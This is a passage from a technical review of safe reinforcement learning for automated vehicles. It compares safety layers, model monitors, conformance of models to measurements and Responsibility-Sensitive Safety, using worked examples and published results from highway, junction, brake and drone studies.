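The agents drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers they replaced, with or without the layer. The human drivers sometimes violated the safe distance to the vehicle ahead. The agents without the layer did so more, and the agents with it never did.

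The study is weaker evidence about lane changes than its title suggests. The recordings average 0.1 lane changes per scenario, so in at least nine out of ten scenarios the human driver reached the goal without leaving the lane. An agent could therefore reach the goal in close to 90 percent of scenarios without learning to change lanes. The trained agents did change lanes, about once every five scenarios, but the goal-reaching rate does not show how well they handled the scenarios that required a lane change.

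### Urban junctions on inD

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) extended the approach to junctions. The agent chooses one of three lane manoeuvres, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations. This gives 63 combinations, and a fail-safe action is the 64th option. The agent normally chooses again every 0.4 seconds. Every action comes with an emergency manoeuvre, which is either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the junction and then brake.

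The safety layer makes two checks. For lane safety, it computes the invariably safe braking set, which contains the positions and speeds from which the car can still brake safely behind the vehicle ahead. During a lane change, the trajectory has to satisfy this condition in both lanes. For junction safety, the layer finds the conflict zones, the parts of the car's path that other vehicles could also enter. It works out how soon another vehicle could reach each zone and treats the zone as blocked from then on. The car may enter a zone only if it can leave before then.

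For example, suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, 7 metres from a conflict zone that is 4 metres long. The car is 4.5 metres long, so it must travel 15.5 metres to clear the zone. If it holds its speed for 0.4 seconds and then accelerates at 8 metres per second squared, the study's limit for all vehicles, it needs 1.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 13.9 metres per second that could accelerate just as hard would have to be more than 28 metres from the zone. Few ordinary cars can accelerate that hard, which would take them from 0 to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds. If the turning car could accelerate only half as hard, the oncoming car would have to be about 32 metres away.

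The researchers tested the system on inD, a set of drone recordings of junctions in Aachen. Bendplatz and Frankenburg are four-way junctions, and Heckstraße is a T-junction. They also trained agents with only one of the two checks. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal in the test scenarios, with the rate of collisions it caused in brackets:

| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
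|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the full safety layer prevented every collision that the agent could have caused, but with it the agent failed to reach its goal in at least 70 percent of the scenarios. At the two four-way junctions, the lane check alone raised goal-reaching by about 10 points and reduced collisions. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions. At the T-junction, however, the lane check slightly lowered goal-reaching and slightly raised collisions on the test data.

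The junction check alone lowered performance by 14 to 23 points. It ignores right of way, so a vehicle that should give way can still block the zone. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the agent mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal without information about signs and traffic lights. They expect traffic rules to make the agent less cautious, though the guarantee would then be narrower.

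They also expect an improvement from the more thorough verification that Pek and colleagues used in Munich, where the car completed its left turn after a short delay. They themselves used two simple emergency manoeuvres because training a learner requires many checks. Even so, 500,000 training steps took about a day.

The tests were easier than real junctions because the researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists, gave the agent exact positions and speeds, and excluded scenarios whose initial state was not invariably safe.

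### Proposing a whole trajectory

In Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, the agent proposes acceleration and steering commands for the next two seconds rather than choosing from a list of manoeuvres. The safety layer then looks for the closest safe trajectory. It first computes everywhere the car could go and removes the areas that other vehicles could legally occupy. The remaining space forms driving corridors. For instance, one corridor might stay behind a truck while another passes it on the left.

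The layer tries the corridors in order, beginning with the one closest to the sideways position the agent was aiming for. In each corridor it solves

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_k \lVert u_k-u_k^{\text{RL}}\rVert^2\quad\text{so that the car stays in the corridor and ends in an invariably safe state,}$$

first for the speed and then for the steering. Here $u_k^{\text{RL}}$ is the agent's proposed command at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the command the car executes. This is projection applied to a whole trajectory, and it can change the manoeuvre as well as the details. If the corridor on the left contains no safe trajectory, the car stays behind the truck. If the layer finds no solution at all, the car continues its previous verified trajectory. When that runs out, a simple emergency planner either brakes or accelerates as hard as possible, without a guarantee.

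Wang and Althoff first tested the layer with random proposals in 2,816 highD scenarios of 40 seconds each. Like the deliberately bad planner in the BMW, random proposals gave the layer no help. The car never caused a collision. It reached the goal in 24 percent of the scenarios and ran out of time in 47 percent.

Wang and Althoff then trained an agent with the layer, and it never caused a collision or left the road. An agent without the layer crashed or left the road in almost every attempt during the first third of its training. They conclude that the guarantee does not impair performance, but they show how often the trained agents reached the goal only as learning curves on the training scenarios, and give no figure to compare with the earlier study's 87.5 percent.

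The layer took 473 milliseconds on average, but the car was supposed to replan every 400. This implementation would therefore be too slow for a real road, although Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the Python parts of the code.

### Collisions that the agent did not cause

These studies can report a collision rate of zero even when other vehicles hit the car. Recorded vehicles can't react, so if the agent brakes where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it. In Wang and Althoff's test with random proposals, 11.5 percent of the scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. In a further 17.6 percent, the layer found no safe trajectory at the start, so about one in seven of the runs that began safely ended in a collision.

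Krasowski and colleagues excluded such collisions from both the highway and the urban results and do not report how many there were. The exclusion fits the definition of legal safety, and a real driver behind the car would usually have braked. But the safety layer can affect how often these collisions happen, since a car that brakes more often is more likely to be hit from behind. A full account of the risk to passengers would include these collisions and would need traffic that reacts to the car.

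### Why goal-reaching can rise or fall

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested agents in both recorded and reacting traffic. The agent controls acceleration and turning directly, and a barrier-function layer makes the smallest change that satisfies the safety constraints. One version of the agent also paid a penalty during training whenever the layer changed its action. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal:

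| Traffic | No safety layer | Safety layer | Safety layer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded (highD) | 83.4% | 93.2% | 88.1% |
| Simulated, reacting (SUMO) | 88.0% | 68.8% | 82.4% |

Neither agent with the layer had an accident. On highD, the layer raised the goal-reaching rate by almost 10 percentage points. Preventing accidents may explain some of this gain, but not all of it, because the unprotected agent crashed or left the road in only 3.8 percent of runs. Wang argues that training could focus on reaching the goal because the agent did not also have to learn safety.

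In the SUMO traffic simulator, the agent reached its goal 19 percentage points less often with the layer. Wang does not explain the fall, but the agent may have come to depend on the layer. Without it, the agent left the road in 34 percent of the SUMO runs, compared with 0.07 percent for the agent trained with a penalty. The second agent had learned to steer on its own, and its performance also fell much less when the traffic changed.

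Caution lowers goal-reaching more directly. Krasowski's dissertation gives the example of a car that slows down to let another vehicle pass and reaches the same goal later. The delay may hardly matter on a real journey, but it can count as a failure in a test with a time limit. In a 12.5-second highway scenario, an agent that averages 1 metre per second less than the recorded driver ends up 12.5 metres behind, which may leave it short of the goal when the recording stops. Some of the failures in these studies may therefore be short delays, but others are more serious, such as when the agent mostly stopped at the fourth Aachen junction.

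The guarantee in Wang's study is also narrower than those in the other three studies. Wang and Althoff later classified it as covering a single time step. When they extended the planning horizon of the barrier-function method, a larger share of runs was unsafe, while their own layer still caused no collisions.

### Checks without a safety proof

Many combined systems check a learned planner's decisions without proving that the result is safe. An early example is *WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019), in which one network chooses among five manoeuvres, such as following, stopping or changing lanes. Each manoeuvre is carried out by its own network. Temporal logic rules determine when a manoeuvre is available. Before the car commits to one, a tree search simulates possible futures and looks for the safest choice.

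At a simulated junction with up to six other vehicles and no turning, the success rate rose from 89.7 to 98.0 percent with the search, and collisions fell from 4.4 to 1.4 percent. Part of the difference may come from the policies, because Lee and colleagues ran every search with a policy that had a 92 percent success rate. The search examines only a sample of possible futures, so it can miss a dangerous one.

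*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on public roads. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer checks whether each planned trajectory is physically possible, obeys traffic rules and avoids the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold a steady speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop, and executes the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

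| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving well behind the human's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Vitelli and colleagues measured a reduction in collisions, which does not establish the safety guarantees they speak of. The layer checks a prediction of what other road users will do, not everything they could do. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer could not restore a comfortable distance. With the layer, there was still one collision every 217 miles, although this counts any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision.

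They also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers, and the layer was in control 7.9 percent of the time. At the simulated collision rate, fewer than one collision would be expected over that distance, so the trial could not show whether driving was safer or more dangerous on real roads than in simulation.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use up to eleven networks for lane keeping and lane changing. A safe-distance rule, based on the same emergency-braking calculation as the other safe distances in this section, decides which networks are active. In CARLA driving simulator tests, the paper reports substantially better safety and efficiency than existing methods. The simulator supplied the exact state of every vehicle, so the tests do not show what happens when sensors misjudge a distance.

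A learned warning can also replace a checking layer. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) train a second network to predict how soon the car will collide or leave the road. The driving policy receives this prediction as an extra input but can ignore it. They test five learning algorithms on recorded Waymo and nuPlan scenes, replayed in a simulator with reacting traffic.

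The warning's effect depended on the algorithm and the data. On the Waymo scenes, it raised one algorithm's success rate from 81 to 90 percent and lowered its safety cost, which counts collisions and driving off the road, from 2.03 to 1.54. On nuPlan, it reduced another algorithm's success rate from 92 to 74 percent and more than doubled its safety cost. The agent with the highest success rate on the Waymo scenes, 93 percent, still drove off the road in 9 percent of them.

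### Planner or learner under the same safety layer

If the safety layer prevents collisions, the case for a learned policy depends on whether it drives better than a conventional planner under the same layer. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, come close to testing this with a drifting car. Drifting means deliberately letting the rear tyres slide through a bend, a skill that could help on slippery roads.

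The agent estimates the road's grip and proposes how tightly the car should turn. A predictive safety filter then simulates the next ten steps and makes the smallest change to the proposed curve that keeps the predicted path within 1.5 metres of the planned line. A separate controller operates the steering and the driven wheels.

In simulation, the agent's average sideways error was 26 percent smaller with the filter than without it. The filtered agent also had half the average sideways error of a conventional planner and computed 3.6 times as fast. But the conventional planner had no filter, so the second comparison combines the effects of learning and the filter.

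The study contains no safety proof either. The filter treats the car's speed and sliding angle as constant over its ten steps, and it does not require the last step to be a state in which the car can stay safe. Early in training, the car still strayed so far that some runs had to stop before they finished. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could save time by removing the filter after enough training. The highway tests on highD are evidence against doing so, since agents trained with a safety layer often crashed once it was gone.

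None of the driving studies in this section tests both a conventional planner and a learned agent under the same safety layer. The closest comparison is the highway test, which covers only learned agents trained in different ways. A simple rule of staying in lane and matching the desired speed would be a useful baseline. Because the highD recordings contain so few lane changes, a vehicle following this rule might reach the goal about as often as the trained agents did.

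## What happens when the model is wrong

A safety layer protects a planner or a learned policy only while the layer's model matches real road conditions. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) identify three assumptions behind safety proofs of this kind. The first is that the system knows the position and speed of everything that matters for safety, at least to within a known error. The second is that the model includes every action that other road users might take. The third is that the equations of motion predict the effects of all these actions accurately enough.

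Safe planning and safe learning both need all three. Pek and Althoff, for example, assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

### Errors that a monitor can catch in time

The model monitor compares the car's last movement with the model, so it can detect an error only after the error has affected the car. Suppose a proof assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, but worn brakes deliver only 3. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to brake 42 metres from an obstacle, so under the model it should stop with 2 metres to spare. Half a second later its speed is 18.5 metres per second instead of 17.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm comes too late, because the car needed 66.7 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. If the car had braked equally hard 100 metres earlier, it would have had plenty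 of room to stop after the same alarm.

If an oncoming driver accelerates harder than the model allows, the alarm helps a turning car that can still stop before the junction, but not one that is already in the oncoming lane. Some perception errors cause no alarm. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives the same incomplete data as the controller, and the car's motion still fits the model.

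Fulton and Platzer point out that the safety guarantee still holds under a deviation from the model only if the deviation is bounded. Engineers therefore have to allow for the deviation in advance, because detecting it afterwards may not be enough.

### Any action or a fixed fallback

When the model monitor fails, Justified Speculative Control lets the agent choose from all its actions, including those the controller monitor would reject. Fulton and Platzer consider this justified because the list of permitted actions came from a model that has just proved wrong. For example, suppose the model contains a stationary car ahead and permits only braking. If that car drives off while a lorry approaches quickly from behind, the best action may be to accelerate, which is not on the old list.

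However, the alarm shows only that the model is wrong, and the forbidden actions may be even more dangerous than the model predicted. In the example with worn brakes, the agent would be free to accelerate just when it needed more room than expected. Its estimates of the value of these actions may also be little better than the numbers it started with, because the controller monitor kept it from trying them in these states during training. A false alarm would remove the restrictions for no reason.

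A fixed fallback avoids these problems. VeriPhy brakes when its model monitor fails, and Pek and Althoff's car continues its stored fail-safe trajectory when no new plan passes verification. Pek and Althoff don't use machine learning to plan these trajectories, because an emergency planner has to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit. But a fallback also depends on a model. Full braking is the wrong response for a car halfway across an oncoming lane, and a stored trajectory may lead into the path of a driver who has broken the rules.

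The argument for the fixed fallback is stronger on a public road. Braking still helps under many model errors, even if it is weaker than expected, and engineers can test one fallback far more thoroughly than everything an agent might try. Letting the agent choose freely makes more sense in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and the agent can learn from it. In their later overview, Fulton and Platzer themselves describe switching to an unverified model as a last resort, for when no verified model fits the observations.

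### Cruise control with random errors

Fulton and Platzer tested the free choice on the cruise control described earlier. At each step, the simulator had a 5 percent chance of shifting the relative position of the two cars by 2 units, which the verified model did not allow. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the policy trained with Justified Speculative Control crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states. The ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

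They also tried a version that uses the model monitor as a source of reward. Outside the model, the agent earns more the closer the observed motion comes to what the model predicts, which encourages it to return to states that the model describes. The table gives the number of starting states that led to a crash:

| Error rate | Without the return reward | With the return reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
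| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The return reward may help at high error rates, but a difference of seven crashes is weak evidence. At the 5 percent error rate, the number of crashes without the reward varied between 3 and 7 when only the length of training changed.

The low crash counts do not settle the argument about the fallback either, because no test included a version that simply braked after an alarm. The errors were also brief. After a sudden shift, the next movement usually fits the model again, so the agent has a free choice for only one step. From more than 12,300 starting states, the policy fell behind the lead car, where a shift of 2 units would rarely matter.

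Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the return reward seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but called it "not a particularly principled approach". They recommended that the system identify why its prediction failed, build a corrected model and derive new control logic from it. In an exploratory experiment, they gave a learner a list of its actions and let it discover their effects. The restrictions it derived worked far better than those based on the designers' original assumptions.

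### Acting safely under several models

If engineers can foresee how a model might be wrong, they can give the car several verified models at the start. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach model update learning. At step $i$, the agent has a set $M_i$ of models that the observations have not yet ruled out. It may take an action only if every one of them permits it:

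$$\{a : CM_m(a,s_i)\ \text{ for every } m\in M_i\}.$$

After the action, the agent discards each model whose model monitor rejects the observed movement:

$$M_{i+1}=\{m\in M_i : MM_m(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})\}.$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 70 metres from a fixed obstacle, and makes a decision every half-second. One model assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared and the other assumes 3. With no disturbance, the car must have more than the following distance for each action:

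| Action | Strong brakes (5 m/s²) | Weak brakes (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | 66.7 m |
| Coast | 50 m | 76.7 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 54.35 m | 83.75 m |

At 70 metres from the obstacle, the car may brake, coast or accelerate under the strong-brakes model, but it may only brake under the weak-brakes model, so it brakes. If its speed half a second later is 17.5 metres per second, the brakes are strong and the agent discards the weak-brakes model. The obstacle is now 60.6 metres away, and the car may take any of the three actions. If its speed is 18.5 metres per second, the agent discards the strong-brakes model instead. The car must then keep braking, and it stops 3.3 metres short of the obstacle. If the agent had relied on the strong-brakes model and coasted for that half-second before braking, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

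The car learns which model is right only by braking, because both models predict the same motion when it coasts. An active version of the algorithm therefore sometimes prioritises a safe action that will rule out a model. At 90 metres, where both models permit all three actions, it might brake just to test the brakes. Fulton and Platzer prove that the probability of keeping a wrong model tends to zero, provided that every state has an action that is safe under all the models and exposes the error.

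That condition is hard to meet on a real road. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared looks the same whether the maximum is 3 or 5, so the car has to brake hard to tell which it is. With another car close behind, that test may be dangerous.

### What the set of models must contain

The safety theorem assumes that one model in the set is accurate. Observations never rule that model out, so every action the agent takes is safe under it, and the usual induction shows that every state is safe. The theorem also requires at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. There may be no such action if the agent must brake for an obstacle ahead under one model and accelerate to escape a car behind under another.

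If no model in the set is accurate, the agent may eventually discard them all. The algorithm as printed allows any action that every remaining model permits, so when none remain it allows every action, as Justified Speculative Control does after an alarm. Adding models makes this less likely, but each one can also restrict what the car may do until observations rule it out.

Fulton and Platzer expand the set with verification-preserving model updates. Such an update changes a model and its proof script together, so that the new model comes with a proof of its own. They describe five kinds:

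- replacing a parameter, such as the braking limit $B$, with a measured value;
- replacing a worst-case bound with a closer approximation;
- adding a disturbance to the equations of motion;
- letting a stationary obstacle move, for example in a circle;
- deriving linear equations of motion, a controller and a proof from recorded data.

The first kind would produce both models in the braking example from a single proof. Developers usually run the updates before the car drives, because changing the proofs takes a lot of computation.

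With these updates, the accurate model no longer has to be in the original set. It is enough that some sequence of updates turns one of the original models $m_0$ into the accurate model $m^*$:

$$m^* = v_n(\cdots v_1(v_0(m_0))\cdots).$$

This is a weaker assumption, but engineers still have to foresee the kind of error, though not its exact size. For example, an update that adds wind to the equations won't help the car avoid a pedestrian the camera has missed.

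In their main experiment, Fulton and Platzer multiplied the acceleration in a cruise-control model by an unknown factor. Unlike the brief shifts in the earlier test, the factor stayed constant throughout each of the 1,000 training runs, though it could change between runs. Model update learning had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times. This shows that a free choice of actions gives little protection when the model stays wrong. But the comparison favoured model update learning, whose models allowed for this kind of error from the start.

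The method can also handle a series of local objectives. In a second simulation, the car crosses a junction with another car in it and then approaches a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. When one task ends, the agent restores the full set of models for the next, because nothing it learned about the other car rules out the pedestrian stepping onto the crossing. Each task must end in a state from which the next can begin safely.

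### Making one model wide enough

Engineers can widen a single model until it covers everything the real car does, a property called conformance, instead of choosing among narrow models. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that an ordinary fitted model is not enough, because engineers fit it to minimise its average error and a safety proof needs a limit on the largest error.

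The weakest form they discuss is reachset conformance. It requires that, at every time step $k$ and in every test case,

$$\mathcal Y_k(\text{real car})\subseteq\mathcal Y_k(\text{model}),$$

where $\mathcal Y_k$ contains all the outputs, such as positions, that are possible at that moment. If the model can't reach a collision, neither can the car.

Some claims need a closer match between the model and the car. Suppose a real car weaves from 10 centimetres left of its lane's centre to 10 centimetres right, while every run of the model stays on the side where it started. At each moment the model's runs cover both positions, which is enough to prove that the car stays in its lane. But the model could also be used to prove that the car never changes sides, which is false. Trace conformance prevents this error by requiring the model to reproduce whole sequences of the car's outputs. Simulation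 conformance also requires it to reproduce the car's internal states, which engineers must then be able to measure. A closer match generally requires more uncertainty in the model, which makes the car more cautious.

Engineers can never establish conformance completely by measurement. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that they can check it only for the samples they have.

### Brakes on a test bench

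*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the front brake of an electric car. The researchers recorded eight stops from 100 km/h on a test bench, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded discs. They took an ordinary model of the brake and added uncertain terms for effects such as changing friction. An optimiser then found the smallest bounds on these terms for which the model's predicted range contained every measurement from six of the stops, and this range also contained the measurements from the other two.

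The drawback was that the model predicted almost the same range of behaviour in every test, so it allowed nearly as much error for a dry brake as for a corroded one. In the earlier example, a car using a single model for braking limits from 3 to 5 would have to plan for 3 on every road. The car at 70 metres could then only brake, even after tests had shown that its brakes were strong.

The statistical guarantee for new stops was also weak. If the new stop comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, the expected probability that the model contains it is at least

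$$1-\frac{\text{number of fitted bounds}}{\text{number of recorded stops}+1}.$$

With six bounds and six stops, the guarantee is only 14 percent. A guarantee of 99 percent would take 599 stops. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees require many more tests, including some with different braking commands.

They then doubled one setting in the software that controls brake pressure. Pressure built up faster, and for part of the next stop it lay outside the range that the old model predicted. A software update can therefore weaken a proof about the car even if the brakes themselves are unchanged. Widening the model to contain the new measurements almost tripled the allowance for error in the measured braking torque. Until such measurements exist, engineers can only add a margin based on judgement, and the model has no statistical guarantee.

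### A bound that changes during flight

A vehicle can recover some of this lost freedom if it measures disturbances as it moves. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small drone in a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls. A simple regression model predicted the mean and standard deviation of the next disturbances from the drone's recent motion. The safety layer then assumed each disturbance would lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

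The layer approved a learned action only if the drone's reachable set avoided the walls and the drone could still return to its current state. Otherwise a conventional controller took over. Inside the canyon, the layer classified 63.1 percent of actions as safe on average, compared with 24.99 percent when it used a fixed worst-case bound. Each figure comes from five flights.

The larger share let the agent learn from more of its own actions, but it came with a weaker guarantee. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, about 1 in 370 falls outside three standard deviations. At the drone's 50 steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds in each direction, even if the prediction is perfect. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also note that the method does not cover a sudden push. A car faces a similar problem when it moves from dry road onto a patch of ice, because its recent motion gives no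 warning of the change. The drone also received its exact position from a motion-capture system, and its backup controller had no safety proof.

### Drivers who break the rules

Measurement cannot put a useful limit on what another driver might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway. If the drivers around it decide to drive into it, it cannot escape, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

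Their answer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is that a self-driving car should never cause an accident and should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Drive cautiously wherever something blocks the view.
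5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without creating a different one.

For the first rule, the safe distance behind another car is

$$v_r\rho+\frac{a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most it may accelerate during that time, $b_r$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_f$ is the most the front car is assumed to brake. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond by braking at $b_r$ or harder after its reaction time. An induction shows that it then never hits the car in front.

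*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the reaction time and, in metres per second squared, 2 for the rear car's acceleration during that time ($a_{\text{accel}}$), 4 for its braking ($b_r$) and 8 for the front car's maximum braking ($b_f$). With both cars at 20 metres per second, the safe distance is 34.1 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less, and a rear car that brakes only at 4 hits it at about 6 metres per second. A larger $b_f$ would prevent this, but if $b_f$ had no limit, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 59.1 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because a car can't determine how hard the one in front is able to brake.

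Pek and Althoff object that the approach can't provide strong guarantees, because others may not follow the common-sense rules it assumes. They add that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could verify its trajectories. The first objection also applies to their own method, which guarantees safety only if others move legally. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) treats the two approaches as alike because both leave out behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. Pek and Althoff's prediction can, however, stop assuming that a driver will obey a rule once that driver has visibly broken it. This helps with a car that is already speeding, but not with the first moment of an unexpected swerve.

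The second objection is stronger. Hasuo describes the distance rule as rigorous but the five principles as informal, so engineers have to translate them into mathematics separately for each of the many kinds of traffic situation. At the time of writing, the existing proofs had not been formalised so that a computer could check them. Hasuo's practical answer is to use the rules in a safety layer that switches to a simple, proven response when a rule is about to be broken. In situations that no rule covers, the main controller drives as safely as it can, without a guarantee.

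Critics object that people break rules, and defenders reply that no definition of safe driving can avoid this problem. Hasuo considers a world without accidents unrealistic and treats the principles as a contract that each driver may rely on the others to follow. Whoever breaks it is liable for the accident. A forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, compares self-driving cars with people, who count as safe drivers even though a negligent driver could still hit them.

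A guarantee that assumes other drivers follow certain rules is a good reply to the demand for absolute safety. Pek and Althoff see another advantage in being able to show who broke the rules after a collision. But assigning blame does not protect the passengers, and the guarantee's value to them depends on how often other drivers break the assumed rules. Engineers can learn that only from traffic data.

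### Specifying what a camera should see

Every check so far starts from positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from camera images, radar and laser scans. A theorem prover can't verify this perception step without a formal specification of correct perception. Fulton and Platzer described that specification as an open problem because, although $p<o$ states the goal of a braking controller, no such formula defines which arrangements of millions of pixels show a pedestrian.

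Researchers can specify parts of the task. Many proofs about image networks show that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. This is useful against deliberate tampering, but a network that misses the same pedestrian in every slightly altered image also satisfies this property. Fulton and colleagues suggest properties that depend on the driving task and on time. For example, the car should not lose track of a cyclist who passes behind a van, and the estimated position of a detected vehicle should not jump 20 metres between consecutive images.

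Such properties are hard to verify with existing tools. Provers for vehicle motion handle time well but work best with perhaps 10 to 15 equations. Network verifiers can handle far more inputs but usually check one image at a time. A network that passed both kinds of test could still mistake a plastic bag for a child, even while tracking it consistently.

Another approach is to measure how often perception fails and add redundant sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death in a billion hours. This assumes that the systems' failures are unrelated, in which case two systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But heavy rain or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle could cause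 both to fail together, and the safety layer would then approve a path through an object that neither had detected.
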